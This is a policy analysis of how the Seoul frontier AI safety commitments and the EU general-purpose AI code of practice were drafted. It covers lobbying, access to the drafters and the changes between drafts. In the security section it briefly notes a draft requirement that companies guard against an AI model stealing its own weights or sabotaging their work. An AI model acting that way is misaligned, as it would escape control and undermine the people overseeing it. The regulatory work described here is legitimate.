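| IV. Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, do not develop or deploy it | Practices 3 and 5 | Commitment to pause training or delay deployment |
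| V. Keep investing in better assessments and safeguards | Advice to refine thresholds and "continually invest" in safeguards | Plans for better tests and regular updates |
| VI. Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Practice 7, on internal accountability | A responsible officer who reports to the board |
| VII. Inform the public, and share more with trusted actors | Practice 6 | Publication of test results where possible |
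| VIII. Explain what part outsiders play | Practices 6 and 7 | Names outside groups that helped design the tests |

Practice 4, on adapting safeguards to each stage, is the only one without its own paragraph, although paragraph I mentions the context in which a company deploys a model.

The match with the UK guide extends to wording. In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, the definition of frontier AI shares 16 consecutive words with the guide's. In paragraph VIII, companies have to explain "how, if at all," outsiders are involved in assessing risks, and the guide uses the same phrase in the same context. Anthropic's policy has no comparable overlap in wording with the Seoul text. The company's ideas therefore probably reached Seoul mostly through the UK guide.

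The opening section has a different source, the eight White House pledges. In it, the companies affirm that they will implement "current best practices", followed by a list of the eight pledges' headings in their original order. The heading on protecting model weights is identical, two others differ by a few words, and the remaining five are shortened. The list uses the American spellings "incentivize" and "prioritize", while the text around it uses the British "organisations" and "behaviours", which suggests that someone pasted the list into a British draft.

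Whoever adapted the American pledges for the Seoul text cut the second half of several headings. The Seoul item on AI-generated content doesn't specify watermarks or data on a file's origin, as the American pledge did. The American pledge on public reporting included effects on fairness and bias, and the one on research included discrimination and privacy. The Seoul text omits all of those subjects. Its red-teaming item covers "severe and novel threats" and no longer mentions societal risks.

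As with the Hiroshima code, the softer wording mattered only for companies outside the original seven. Nine of the 16 Seoul signatories were outside that group, including Mistral AI in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. For them, the list was a shortened version of what the seven American companies had promised ten months earlier, under a title that presented it as established good practice.

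### What grew weaker and what grew firmer

No company had promised to follow the UK guide, so any recommendation dropped between October and May had never bound anyone. But the guide is the best available record of what the UK government thought a good framework should contain, and the Seoul commitments omit several of its stricter points.

Under the guide, a company would tell the relevant authorities when a model met a threshold and what safeguards it proposed. It would inform them again before deployment, once it had applied the safeguards and assessed the remaining risk. The Seoul text has no such trigger. Paragraph VII says that companies should share details they cannot publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate", which lets each company decide what is appropriate.

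A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. The guide had referred more broadly to any national or intergovernmental body with a suitable mandate. None of the 16 signatories has its headquarters in the UK (Google DeepMind does, but its American parent is the signatory). The British government, which helped launch the text, is therefore not the home government of any signatory and can see confidential details only if a company chooses to trust it.

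The standard for thresholds also became looser. The British guide called for "specific, testable observations", so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met a threshold. A definition at the end of the Seoul text says only that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", without specifying who should be able to do so. Anthropic's 50% score would meet the guide's standard and its threshold for misuse probably would not, but a company could defend either under the Seoul wording. There was a legitimate reason to relax the standard, since even the guide acknowledged that nobody could yet define tests that would reliably detect every risk.

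Some recommendations vanished completely:

- Before training a model, companies would describe it to the authorities and justify why the training run was safe enough.
- They would report safety incidents and near misses to the authorities.
- They would audit their training data for material that could make a model more dangerous.
- They would consider the particular risks of releasing a model's weights.

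The last omission made it easier for open-weight developers such as Meta and Mistral AI to sign. It also counts against the theory that closed developers used the Seoul text to burden their open-weight rivals.

The promise to stop, by contrast, became firmer. The guide suggested that companies commit to taking certain steps only with specific safeguards in place, and that they prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before those safeguards were ready. In paragraph IV of the Seoul text, the companies make such a commitment and spell out the extreme case. In the document's strongest sentence, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. How much this demands in practice still depends on the company, which judges whether its safeguards are sufficient and can set its own thresholds high enough that it never has to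 stop.

The Seoul text is also firmer about publication. The guide suggested that companies "consider publicising" summaries of their risk assessments and said that thresholds "may be made public". In Seoul, the companies promised to publish a whole framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The text adds that they should explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable risk. Outsiders can at least read and criticize such a document. The changes after October mostly strengthened commitments to public statements that the companies would write themselves, while weakening those that covered what governments would learn in private or could verify.

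### Who drafted the Seoul text

The two governments have published very little about how they negotiated the commitments. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, participants raised "more ambitious policies" on AI safety and agreed to return to them at the summits in South Korea and France, according to the UK government. The next public record is the finished text, published on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit. The companies must have agreed to it before then, because the announcement included statements from most of them.

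Officials and companies described the authorship differently. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, welcomed commitments "established by global AI companies in collaboration with" the two governments, while Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, thanked the governments for their leadership in "developing a framework". Anna Makanju of OpenAI said the commitments would spread practices like the Preparedness Framework, the safety framework OpenAI had adopted the year before. David Zapolsky of Amazon called the commitments in many ways the culmination of a multi-year effort to establish global norms.

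People quoted in press releases tend to be generous with credit, so these remarks are weak evidence. The shared wording is better evidence, and it suggests that British officials, or someone working from their guide, drafted the eight paragraphs. It does not show how much the companies edited them.

Specialists outside government may also have contributed to the Seoul text. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that some of its staff were seconded that year to the UK's technology department and its AI Security Institute, and that GovAI attended the Seoul summit. After the summit, GovAI gave some signatories feedback on their frameworks. None of this shows that anyone from GovAI worked on the text itself.

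It is also unclear why the points on government oversight became weaker. The companies had an obvious interest in avoiding a duty to report to officials, and they showed signs of reluctance at the time. At Bletchley Park, four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. The Seoul text, published a few weeks later, does not repeat the Bletchley promise. Paragraph I says only that risk assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by home governments, "as appropriate".

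But the governments also had reason to accept softer wording, because they wanted signatures from companies in several countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates. A Chinese developer could hardly have promised to report its most dangerous results to London, and leaving such matters to home governments would have removed that obstacle. Without drafts or correspondence, it is impossible to tell whether companies demanded the changes or officials made them in advance to get more signatures.

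The governments had no thresholds of their own either. On the second day of the summit, 27 countries agreed to start developing shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The 16 companies had already promised to set their own thresholds.

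## How the EU code of practice was drafted and who had access

The drafting of the EU code is much better documented than that of the White House pledges or the Seoul commitments. The Commission named the 13 experts who wrote the code and published three drafts before the final text. The dispute is therefore less about who the drafters were than about who had access to them. Campaign groups had a point when they complained, based on a count of meetings, that the companies had privileged access, and so did Google when it complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the companies.

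### Three drafts and a final text

The AI Act did not require the Commission to consult widely. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, explains that Article 56 makes the AI Office and the AI Board responsible for what the code covers. The article allows, but does not require, the Office to encourage other stakeholders to take part in the drafting.

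The AI Office put out an open call for participants on 30 July 2024. According to the European Commission's March 2025 web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants attended the online opening plenary on 30 September. They included model providers, companies that build on providers' models, trade associations, rightsholders, civil society groups and academics. Marcelin and Apraxine give a higher figure, nearly 1,400, for the first round of drafting.

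The Office divided the work among four working groups and chose their chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied. These 13 people wrote the text. Officials organized the meetings, kept the records and briefed the member states, whose representatives also met the chairs between drafts.

Each round followed much the same steps. The chairs published a draft, and participants discussed it in online working group meetings and sent written comments through a survey. Model providers met the chairs separately. A plenary summed up the round, and the chairs revised the text. The second draft, for example, came out on 19 December 2024. The working groups met in the week of 13 January, the providers had their workshops a week later, and the plenary followed on 27 January. Participants also had until 31 January to comment on a separate template for the training data summaries that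 providers must publish.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) appeared on 11 March, and the chairs' opening statement gave participants 19 days, until 30 March, to comment in writing. The AI Office did not consult them on another draft. It missed the Act's deadline of 2 May, and the Commission published the final text, with 40 measures, on 10 July. For more than three months, most participants could neither see the revised text nor formally comment on it.

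The AI Office and the AI Board confirmed on 1 August that the code was adequate. The Commission could then also approve it through an implementing act, which would make it generally valid throughout the EU. Marcelin and Apraxine note that a committee of experts from the member states could reject such an act by a qualified majority.

### Who could talk to the chairs

The providers' workshops began on 23 October 2024, and the AI Office scheduled the fourth set for the week of 24 March 2025. The European Commission justified them by saying that providers were the "main addressees" of the code. It openly described the workshops as additional to the providers' place in the plenary and wrote that the AI Office was "ensuring transparency into these discussions".

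The most detailed account of how this worked for everyone else is *Coded for Privileged Access*, published on 30 April 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl, two campaign groups that oppose corporate influence on EU policy. It draws on interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous, and on confidential lobby papers that Microsoft and Google had sent to member states.

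According to the two groups, nearly 400 organizations took part in the drafting. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of those invited to the provider workshops. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list also included some European developers, such as France's Mistral AI. The remaining 350 or so organizations could not attend the workshops.

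In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. Some speaking slots were available, but the deadline to apply sometimes passed before the Office had shared the document under discussion. Sources told the two groups that officials sometimes sidestepped controversial questions.

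| Channel | Model providers | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Plenaries and working group meetings | Open | Open |
| Written comments on the three public drafts | Open | Open |
| Workshops with the chairs | Four rounds, October 2024 to March 2025 | One, for civil society, after the third draft |
| Minutes of the provider workshops | Providers attended the workshops | Not distributed, according to participants |

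Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop. When they got one, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible, according to Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19. The timing probably mattered more than the number of meetings, because if a provider explained in October why a measure would not work, the chairs could take that into account in every later draft, while a rights group that made its case in person only after the third draft could influence just one more revision.

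Participants outside the companies also had trouble finding each other. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants and did not receive one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards. The third draft arrived almost a month late and without notice, which was hard on organizations with one or two people following the whole process. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others stayed because they feared the text would become even weaker without them, though one representative worried that staying would give the code legitimacy.

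Nearly all the people Corporate Europe Observatory quotes from interviews belong to rights groups, think tanks, nonprofits or writers' organizations. None is a chair, an AI Office official or an employee of a model provider, and the Commission had not replied by the time of publication. The European Writers' Council later endorsed the findings in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), but this is not independent evidence because its leaders were among the interviewees. The account is one-sided about motives, such as whether officials avoided difficult questions on purpose. Its main point is reliable because the Commission itself described the extra workshops.

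That makes the Commission's reply puzzling. Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". That was true of the plenaries, working groups and surveys, but not of the workshops. The Commission would have had a better case if it had defended the workshops.

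### The case for the workshops

The code sets out how providers should test models, protect them from theft and document them. The Commission wanted it to incorporate "state-of-the-art practices", and many of these exist only inside a few companies. Chairs who want to know how long an evaluation takes, or whether it gives the same result twice, have to ask someone who has run it. An engineer would presumably say very little about this in front of 1,000 people, including competitors.

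Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, told the two campaign groups that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. The AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave the providers direct access. Outsiders had more access than they did in the drafting of the other international texts. Nobody outside the negotiations seems to have been able to comment on a draft of the Seoul commitments, and a rights group had one of the six seats on the panel in Luleå that preceded the Hiroshima code.

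The need for technical advice is a good reason for the AI Office to have met providers separately. It does not explain why other participants received no minutes, which officials could have edited to remove trade secrets, or why civil society had to wait until the end. Providers know most about how to run a test, but the chairs also had to decide which harms were worth testing for. The specialists on discrimination or copyright were often in the organizations that had to submit their questions through Slido.

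### What the companies complained about

According to the two campaign groups, Google told the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. By the groups' own figures, providers made up roughly one in ten of the participating organizations. A minority that small can easily lose when participants vote on which questions to ask. But the 13 experts did not decide the text by vote, and providers could question the chairs directly in the workshops.

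Google also objected to the people in charge, whom it described differently to different audiences. On 17 February 2025 it told the German finance ministry, in an English paper titled *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, that "members of civil society" led the working groups. On the same day it sent members of the German parliament a paper in German, *AI Act Code of Practice*, in which it called the same people scientists and academic experts. The second description is much closer to the Commission's. Google filed the papers in Germany's public register of lobbying, the Lobbyregister, whose entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025) identifies them as Google's and gives their dates and recipients.

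The register also shows that Google sent German ministries and legislators six papers on the subject, 130 pages in total, between October 2024 and February 2025. This was a route to influence outside the AI Office, because Germany has a seat on the AI Board, which assessed the code. Civil society groups could also write to national governments, but an organization with one person following the process could not have done this in many countries.

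The industry's main complaint was about the code's scope. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on the pro-industry blog Disruptive Competition Project, says the drafting "went off track early in the process" because the experts ignored the limits that legislators had agreed on. Its example is mandatory external assessments, which it says negotiators explicitly rejected when they wrote the Act. Google made much the same complaint to the German finance ministry. On this argument, if a code asks for more than the law does, companies that sign it are worse off than those that do not, so few will sign.

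This objection is serious in principle, because thirteen appointed experts have no mandate to change what elected legislators agreed. But the Act's duties on general-purpose models are broad, and Marcelin and Apraxine point out that companies could meet them by different technical means. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the negotiators of December 2023 deliberately left important safeguards on fundamental rights and copyright for the code to spell out. The drafters therefore had to make some choices that legislators had avoided, and a company could describe almost any strict choice as going beyond the Act.

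Signatories would also not necessarily be worse off than companies that stay outside the code. Those companies have to show that their own methods meet the Act's requirements equally well, and Nemitz and Oueslati argue that this takes extensive effort. Following a somewhat stricter code could still be less work.

A company's complaint about the content of a draft is not evidence that it had poor access, because the company could meet the chairs four times and still lose an argument. The workshops gave providers an opportunity to weaken the code, but only a comparison of the drafts can show whether they succeeded.

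### The closed months before publication

Lobbying continued after the third draft, when the consultation had ended. According to Kroet, the Commission confirmed in late April that it had received a letter from the US government's mission to the EU objecting to the code. The two campaign groups cite a Bloomberg report that the mission called the code excessively burdensome and urged a pause in implementing the Act.

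Nemitz and Oueslati made a more specific accusation on 30 June 2025, ten days before the code was published. They wrote that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and given them "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". If true, this is more serious than the workshops, because everyone knew about those and could read the drafts discussed there. Companies that alone saw the text in June could have asked for changes that nobody else knew about in time to oppose them.

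The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The article is an opinion piece that cites no document or witness for the claim and does not name the companies. Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati, who wrote it, were well placed to hear such things. Nemitz had retired from a senior Commission post earlier that year, and Oueslati worked on the Act's implementation at The Future Society, a nonprofit. Both were also campaigning for a strict code. The investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl supports part of their account by documenting Google's private meeting with the Commission in January, but it came out two months too early to confirm who saw the final text. Regnier's denial also came too early to rebut the claim.

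The companies could also influence the code during those months without special access, because it was voluntary and the Commission wanted the largest developers to sign. Meta announced in February 2025, while the chairs were still working on the third draft, that it would not sign. A civil society representative told the two campaign groups that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so officials wanted to concede "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using, because it could make the code generally valid without any signatures. A threat not to sign could work only if officials measured success by signatures, as some apparently did by mid-2025.

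### The consultants who ran the process

MLex reported in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* that external consultants would manage the drafting process for the AI Office. The work went to a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. The Commission had already hired them under a broader contract from 2022.

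All three had ties to companies that the code would cover, according to Corporate Europe Observatory:

- Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working for the AI Office. Wavestone also worked with Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses.
- Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, described itself as "a key partner" of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others.
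- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members paid between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, and in return could join its task forces and comment on its research priorities.

Earlier press coverage reported that Wavestone had no general-purpose model providers as clients. That may have been narrowly accurate, since a partner that helps sell Microsoft's products to French companies is not necessarily paid by Microsoft. But such a partner still has a commercial interest in how strictly the EU treats those products.

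Insiders said that the consultants managed relations with stakeholders, handled communications and collected questions for meetings, none of which involves writing the code. However, the consultants also reviewed or summarized written comments for use in the drafting. Hundreds of organizations commented on each draft, so the chairs could hardly have read everything closely, and a summary can make an objection look marginal or widely shared. There is no evidence that the consultants slanted any summary, but written comments were the main way for participants outside the workshops to reach the chairs, and those comments passed through firms with ties to the providers.

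Under EU rules, the Commission must reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its impartiality, and it asked bidders for this contract to declare any conflicts. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament, told the two groups that the Commission has wide discretion and that ties to an industry are not automatically a conflict. He considered the arrangement "not illegal" but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view. He wanted to know whether the consortium had declared its ties and whether the Commission had checked for itself. Wavestone declined to discuss its tasks and did not answer questions about conflicts. The other two firms did not respond.

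On 4 June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025), they argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI and that the Commission should have rejected them. In a 2020 case, the Ombudsman had already warned against giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the two groups also said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions.

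Neither the Ombudsman nor the Commission appears to have published a finding on the consultants. In 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, listed three open inquiries into AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. They covered the development of AI standards, the use of AI by experts who assess funding bids, and possible gaps between the AI Act and the code, including on energy reporting. The last of these concerned the content of the code, and a member of the European Parliament had raised it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Anjinho closed the energy inquiry in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data.

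## What changed between the drafts of the EU code

Companies got several, but not all, of the changes they asked for in the EU code. By July 2025, four of the seven provisions in the table below had changed in the companies' favour: those on discrimination, copyright checks, the security of model weights and publication. Incident reporting requirements became stricter, and those on external evaluation changed partly in the companies' favour and partly against them. Whistleblower protection became narrower, for reasons that seem mostly legal.

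The chairs explained many of their changes in notes to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, and to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of March 2025. They sometimes wrote that providers had objected to a measure, but more often they credited "stakeholders", a term that could mean a company such as Google or a rights group. In the table, a cause is "documented" if the chairs wrote that a change responded to feedback. A cause is "inferred" if companies asked for a change and later got it, but the chairs gave a different reason or none.

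| Provision | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 | Companies' position | Movement and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory risk | Optional risk | Not among the mandatory risks | Google and Microsoft: make it optional | Towards companies; inferred |
| Copyright checks on third-party datasets | Seek assurances, or test samples | Ask whether crawlers obeyed opt-outs | No separate measure | Google: "reasonable efforts" only | Towards companies; inferred |
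| External evaluation before release | For some risks | For all identified risks, with exceptions | Kept, with exceptions | Google: should not be mandatory | Both ways; exceptions documented |
| Incident reporting | "Without undue delay" | First report within 2 to 15 days | Deadlines kept | Broad support, according to the chairs | Away from companies; documented |
| Security of model weights | Fixed level and a list of measures | Same level, measures as examples | Each company defines its goal | Google: rules too prescriptive in general | Towards companies; partly documented |
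| Whistleblower protection | Reporting channels and no retaliation | No retaliation | Part of a measure on risk culture | No specific demand in Google's summary | Narrower; March change documented |
| Publication of safety frameworks | Required, with redactions | Only where necessary | Summaries, only where necessary | Google: disclosure excessive | Towards companies; partly documented |

### Discrimination

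The first draft, published in November 2024, listed six types of systemic risk. One was large-scale discrimination, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In December the chairs narrowed this to illegal discrimination and excluded intentional misuse. They were concerned about models that help make important decisions about large numbers of people, and about bias spreading from one model to the products built on it. Every signatory would have had to assess this risk, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation and loss of human oversight.

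Google and Microsoft asked member states to support moving discrimination to the optional risks. Corporate Europe Observatory, which saw both lobbying papers, found that they made the request in identical words and concluded that the companies had coordinated. The companies could also have copied the passage from a trade association, which would be a looser kind of coordination. In March the chairs made the change, and non-discrimination became one example in a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration".

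The chairs gave a legal reason, writing that they had limited the mandatory list to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities and that other laws, including the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, dealt better with some of the risks they had removed. This is reasonable, because the Act defines systemic risk partly by those capabilities, and much simpler systems can discriminate too. But the definition also refers to a model's reach and to harm to fundamental rights, so the chairs could also have defended keeping discrimination on the mandatory list. If thousands of employers screen applicants with products built on one model, its bias could affect far more people than any single employer's could.

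The March draft still listed discriminatory bias among the model tendencies that companies should treat as possible sources of risk, and it would have required companies to explain to the AI Office how they had selected the risks they assessed. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 objected that providers would decide for themselves which harms were foreseeable. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" to Commission Vice-President Virkkunen. The final text kept the March draft's four mandatory risks, which did not include discrimination.

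The chairs changed their description of the manipulation risk at the same time. In December their examples included large-scale election interference. In March they focused on the distortion of people's decisions, for instance through fraud, and put risks to democratic processes on the optional list.

Of the changes between drafts, the one on discrimination comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's criteria for regulatory capture. Two companies asked for the risk to be removed, while others wanted it to be mandatory, and the text then changed in the companies' favor. The request is documented, but its effect on the text is an inference, which is fairly strong because the request was so specific. The public benefit of the longer list of risks is also still disputable.

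### Copyright checks on datasets

In a paper for the Swedish government, the employers' federation BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter, because it concerned how companies collect their data. A nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had also resisted external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

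Under the December draft, a company that obtained a ready-made collection of books to train a model, for example, would ask the supplier for assurances that the collection complied with copyright law and consider whether they were plausible. If the assurances were insufficient, or if the collection was freely available and had no supplier, the company would examine random samples.

Under the March draft, the company would only make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that gathered any material from the web had obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated programs which pages to avoid. This check is of little use for detecting a library of pirated books uploaded as a single file. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta used such a library, LibGen, to train its Llama 3 model. The nonprofit Open Future warned that the March draft left the downloading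 of pirated books outside the code.

The final text omits even this question. The March draft had six copyright measures, while Marcelin and Apraxine count five in the final text, which leaves out the measure on third-party datasets.

The March draft changed what companies had to find out more than it changed how much effort they had to make. Corporate Europe Observatory describes the change as a retreat from due diligence to "reasonable efforts", which is only partly right, because most steps of the December measure already required no more than "reasonable and proportionate efforts". Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* had asked for due diligence to be subject to "reasonable efforts", so the March draft gave Google more than that paper requested. The papers that Google and Microsoft sent to member states went further and objected that the copyright measures would "reverse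 the burden of proof". The March draft fits that complaint better. The chairs wrote that they had retained the core elements in a "simplified and clearer form", which does not explain why they dropped the sampling.

Other copyright provisions changed in different ways:

- In December companies promised reasonable efforts to ensure that they had lawful access to content. In March this became a flat promise not to circumvent paywalls and similar barriers, which is firmer but covers less.
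- The rule against crawling piracy sites had covered "widely known" ones. In March it covered only those that European courts or authorities had recognized as such.
- Publishing a summary of the company's copyright policy went from a commitment to something the chairs encouraged.
- Companies had promised "best efforts" to prevent models from reproducing protected works. In March they promised "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of their doing so repeatedly.

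The chairs partly reversed the last of these changes in July. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the final text requires "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent models from reproducing protected training content. The March draft had exempted developers of open-source models from prohibiting infringing uses, but they must now at least warn users against such uses. Marcelin and Apraxine report that rightsholders and other civil society representatives acknowledged improvements in the final version but were still dissatisfied. The closed drafting after March therefore produced concessions to rightsholders as well as to the companies.

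### External evaluation and incident reports

The companies opposed the whole principle of external evaluation, so it is a better test of their influence than copyright. Google argued that mandatory third-party assessments contradicted the Act's risk-based approach and could expose its intellectual property. The Disruptive Competition Project also wanted the assessments removed.

According to the chairs' notes on the first round, providers feared that compulsory assessments would amount to a system of approval before release, and pointed out that few organizations were ready to carry them out. Other participants wanted mandatory tests by outsiders before any release. In December the chairs chose a compromise. A company would need outside assessors for a risk only if it lacked expertise on that risk or could not show that its model added nothing to the danger from models already on the market.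 If it found nobody qualified after searching in good faith, it could rely on its own tests.

In March the chairs broadened the general rule. Outsiders would assess every systemic risk the company had identified, unless the model was a safe derivative of an existing model or at least as safe as one already on sale. But they also delayed the rule until 2 November 2025 and let companies refuse assessors who would not protect their trade secrets. The chairs wrote that both of these changes responded to stakeholders' concerns.

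The rules for research after release became more demanding. Companies would give independent researchers free credits to test their models, including versions without some safeguards. In most cases, companies could delay publication of the researchers' findings by at most 30 days, down from 60 in the December draft. The final text still required outside evaluation before release, except when a model was similar to a safe one or when a company had looked for an outside evaluator and failed to find one. The companies therefore failed to remove the requirement, but they won exceptions that could cover many releases, particularly of models that improve only slightly on their predecessors.

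On serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruptions of infrastructure, the code became stricter with little apparent resistance. The December draft required reports "without undue delay" and set no deadlines. In March the chairs adapted deadlines from the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity incident, including the theft of model weights
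- ten days for grave physical harm to a person
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations

Companies would also have to keep their records for 36 months instead of 12. The chairs wrote that there was broad agreement that incident reporting was important and that several participants had asked for the longer period. Companies may have objected less because the Act already required them to report serious incidents.

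### Security, whistleblowers and publication

The December draft set level 3 on a scale developed by RAND as the minimum security for unreleased model weights. Protection at this level should stop well-resourced criminals and malicious employees, though not necessarily a hostile state. The chairs listed measures such as encrypting stored weights and limiting who could access them.

In March the drafters kept level 3 but turned the measures into examples, in response to complaints that the rules were too prescriptive. They did not say who had complained. Some of the other changes made the code stricter. The December draft had only encouraged companies to move towards level 4 if they foresaw attacks by more capable adversaries, but the March draft required it. Companies would also have to guard against an AI model that tried to steal its own weights or sabotage their work.

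The final text lets each company define its own security goal, as long as the goal covers at least threats from insiders and non-state outsiders. A company facing unusual threats might use this freedom well, but without a fixed level, outside observers lose a common standard for comparing companies. The link to lobbying is weaker here than on discrimination, because Google complained in its summary about "technically unsound safety requirements" generally, without mentioning RAND's levels.

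The whistleblower section of the December draft restated parts of an existing EU directive. Companies with more than 50 employees would set up confidential reporting channels, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. In March the chairs moved these details to a note and left a shorter commitment not to retaliate against workers who told the authorities about systemic risks. They explained that restating the directive could create legal uncertainty if the two texts diverged.

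The final text has no separate commitment on retaliation and covers it under a measure on healthy risk culture, which makes it less prominent. Employees of large companies probably lost little, because the directive still applied to their employers. The March commitment had also covered companies too small for the directive.

Company influence is clearer in the rules on publication. After the first draft, providers told the chairs that publishing reports on the risks of each model was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The chairs responded in December by allowing companies to redact sensitive commercial information and publish shorter documents. Companies would still have had to publish their safety frameworks.

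The March draft required companies to publish frameworks and reports only where this was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The chairs wrote that they had made this change to align the code with the Act, and noted that publication "already is a common practice in the industry". The Seoul signatories had already promised to publish their frameworks, so the new condition probably saved them little work, but it gave them more room to stop publishing later. The final text kept the condition and required only summaries.

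### Less paperwork

Google's influence on the code's reporting rules is easier to trace than its influence on most of the safety rules. In February 2025 it complained about the draft's six-monthly reports and its performance indicators, saying the indicators created "perverse incentives". Some indicators were numerical targets, such as giving independent researchers access to a released model within 30 days of a request. Others only called for a document, such as a written whistleblower policy.

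By March the chairs had dropped every indicator and the six-monthly reports on whether a company had followed its framework. They wrote that many stakeholders, "in particular providers", had worried about paperwork that did little for safety. Instead of the six-monthly reports, companies would review their framework's adequacy once a year, or sooner if circumstances changed significantly. The chairs wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments in place of the indicators.

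Some of these changes may have improved the code. A target can reward companies for meeting a number, and engineers who write unnecessary reports have less time for testing. But outsiders also lost a way to check whether companies were keeping their promises. Comparing companies became harder too. In December, companies were to define their risk levels on a common scale where possible, but the chairs dropped this in March because it conflicted with the freedom they had given companies to define the levels differently.

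### Refusing to sign as a bargaining tool

Companies could pressure the Commission without winning any technical argument because it wanted their signatures. In a confidential lobbying paper early in 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" that threatened AI innovation in Europe. In February, Meta announced that it would not sign, and Google cast doubt on its own participation.

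About a week after Meta and Google criticized the code, Virkkunen told the AI summit in Paris that it would not create "any extra burden". The March draft, which had lighter paperwork and narrower copyright measures, appeared about a month later. This sequence suggests that the threat worked, but the chairs also had hundreds of written comments to consider, and nobody has published an instruction from the Commission to soften the text.

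The US government increased the pressure. At the same summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" the technology. Corporate Europe Observatory also points to an order President Trump issued that month, threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes and fines on American technology companies. The US mission's letter objecting to the code became public in late April, more than six weeks after the third draft, so it is unlikely to explain the March changes on discrimination or datasets. The letter could have influenced the final text, but the chairs did not give way on everything after it arrived, because they made the wording on copyright in models' output stricter.

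Nemitz and Oueslati argued in June 2025 that the Commission was giving in to a weak threat. Companies could refuse to sign the code, but they still had to comply with the Act if they wanted to sell in Europe. The Commission could adopt the code without any signatures, "potentially in a more rigorous version", and make it the official way of judging compliance. Nemitz and Oueslati added that companies often call rules unworkable and then comply. Google, for example, first said it could not handle requests under the EU's right to be forgotten, but now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year.

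Their legal argument is sound, so the Commission did not have to accept a weaker code to have any rules at all. But member states could have blocked the adoption of a stricter code, and Google was lobbying at least one of them, Germany. The further the text went beyond the wording of the Act, the more easily companies could have challenged it. If most of them had not signed, the AI Office would also have had to examine each company's methods separately, so the Commission had a practical reason to want signatures as well as a political one.

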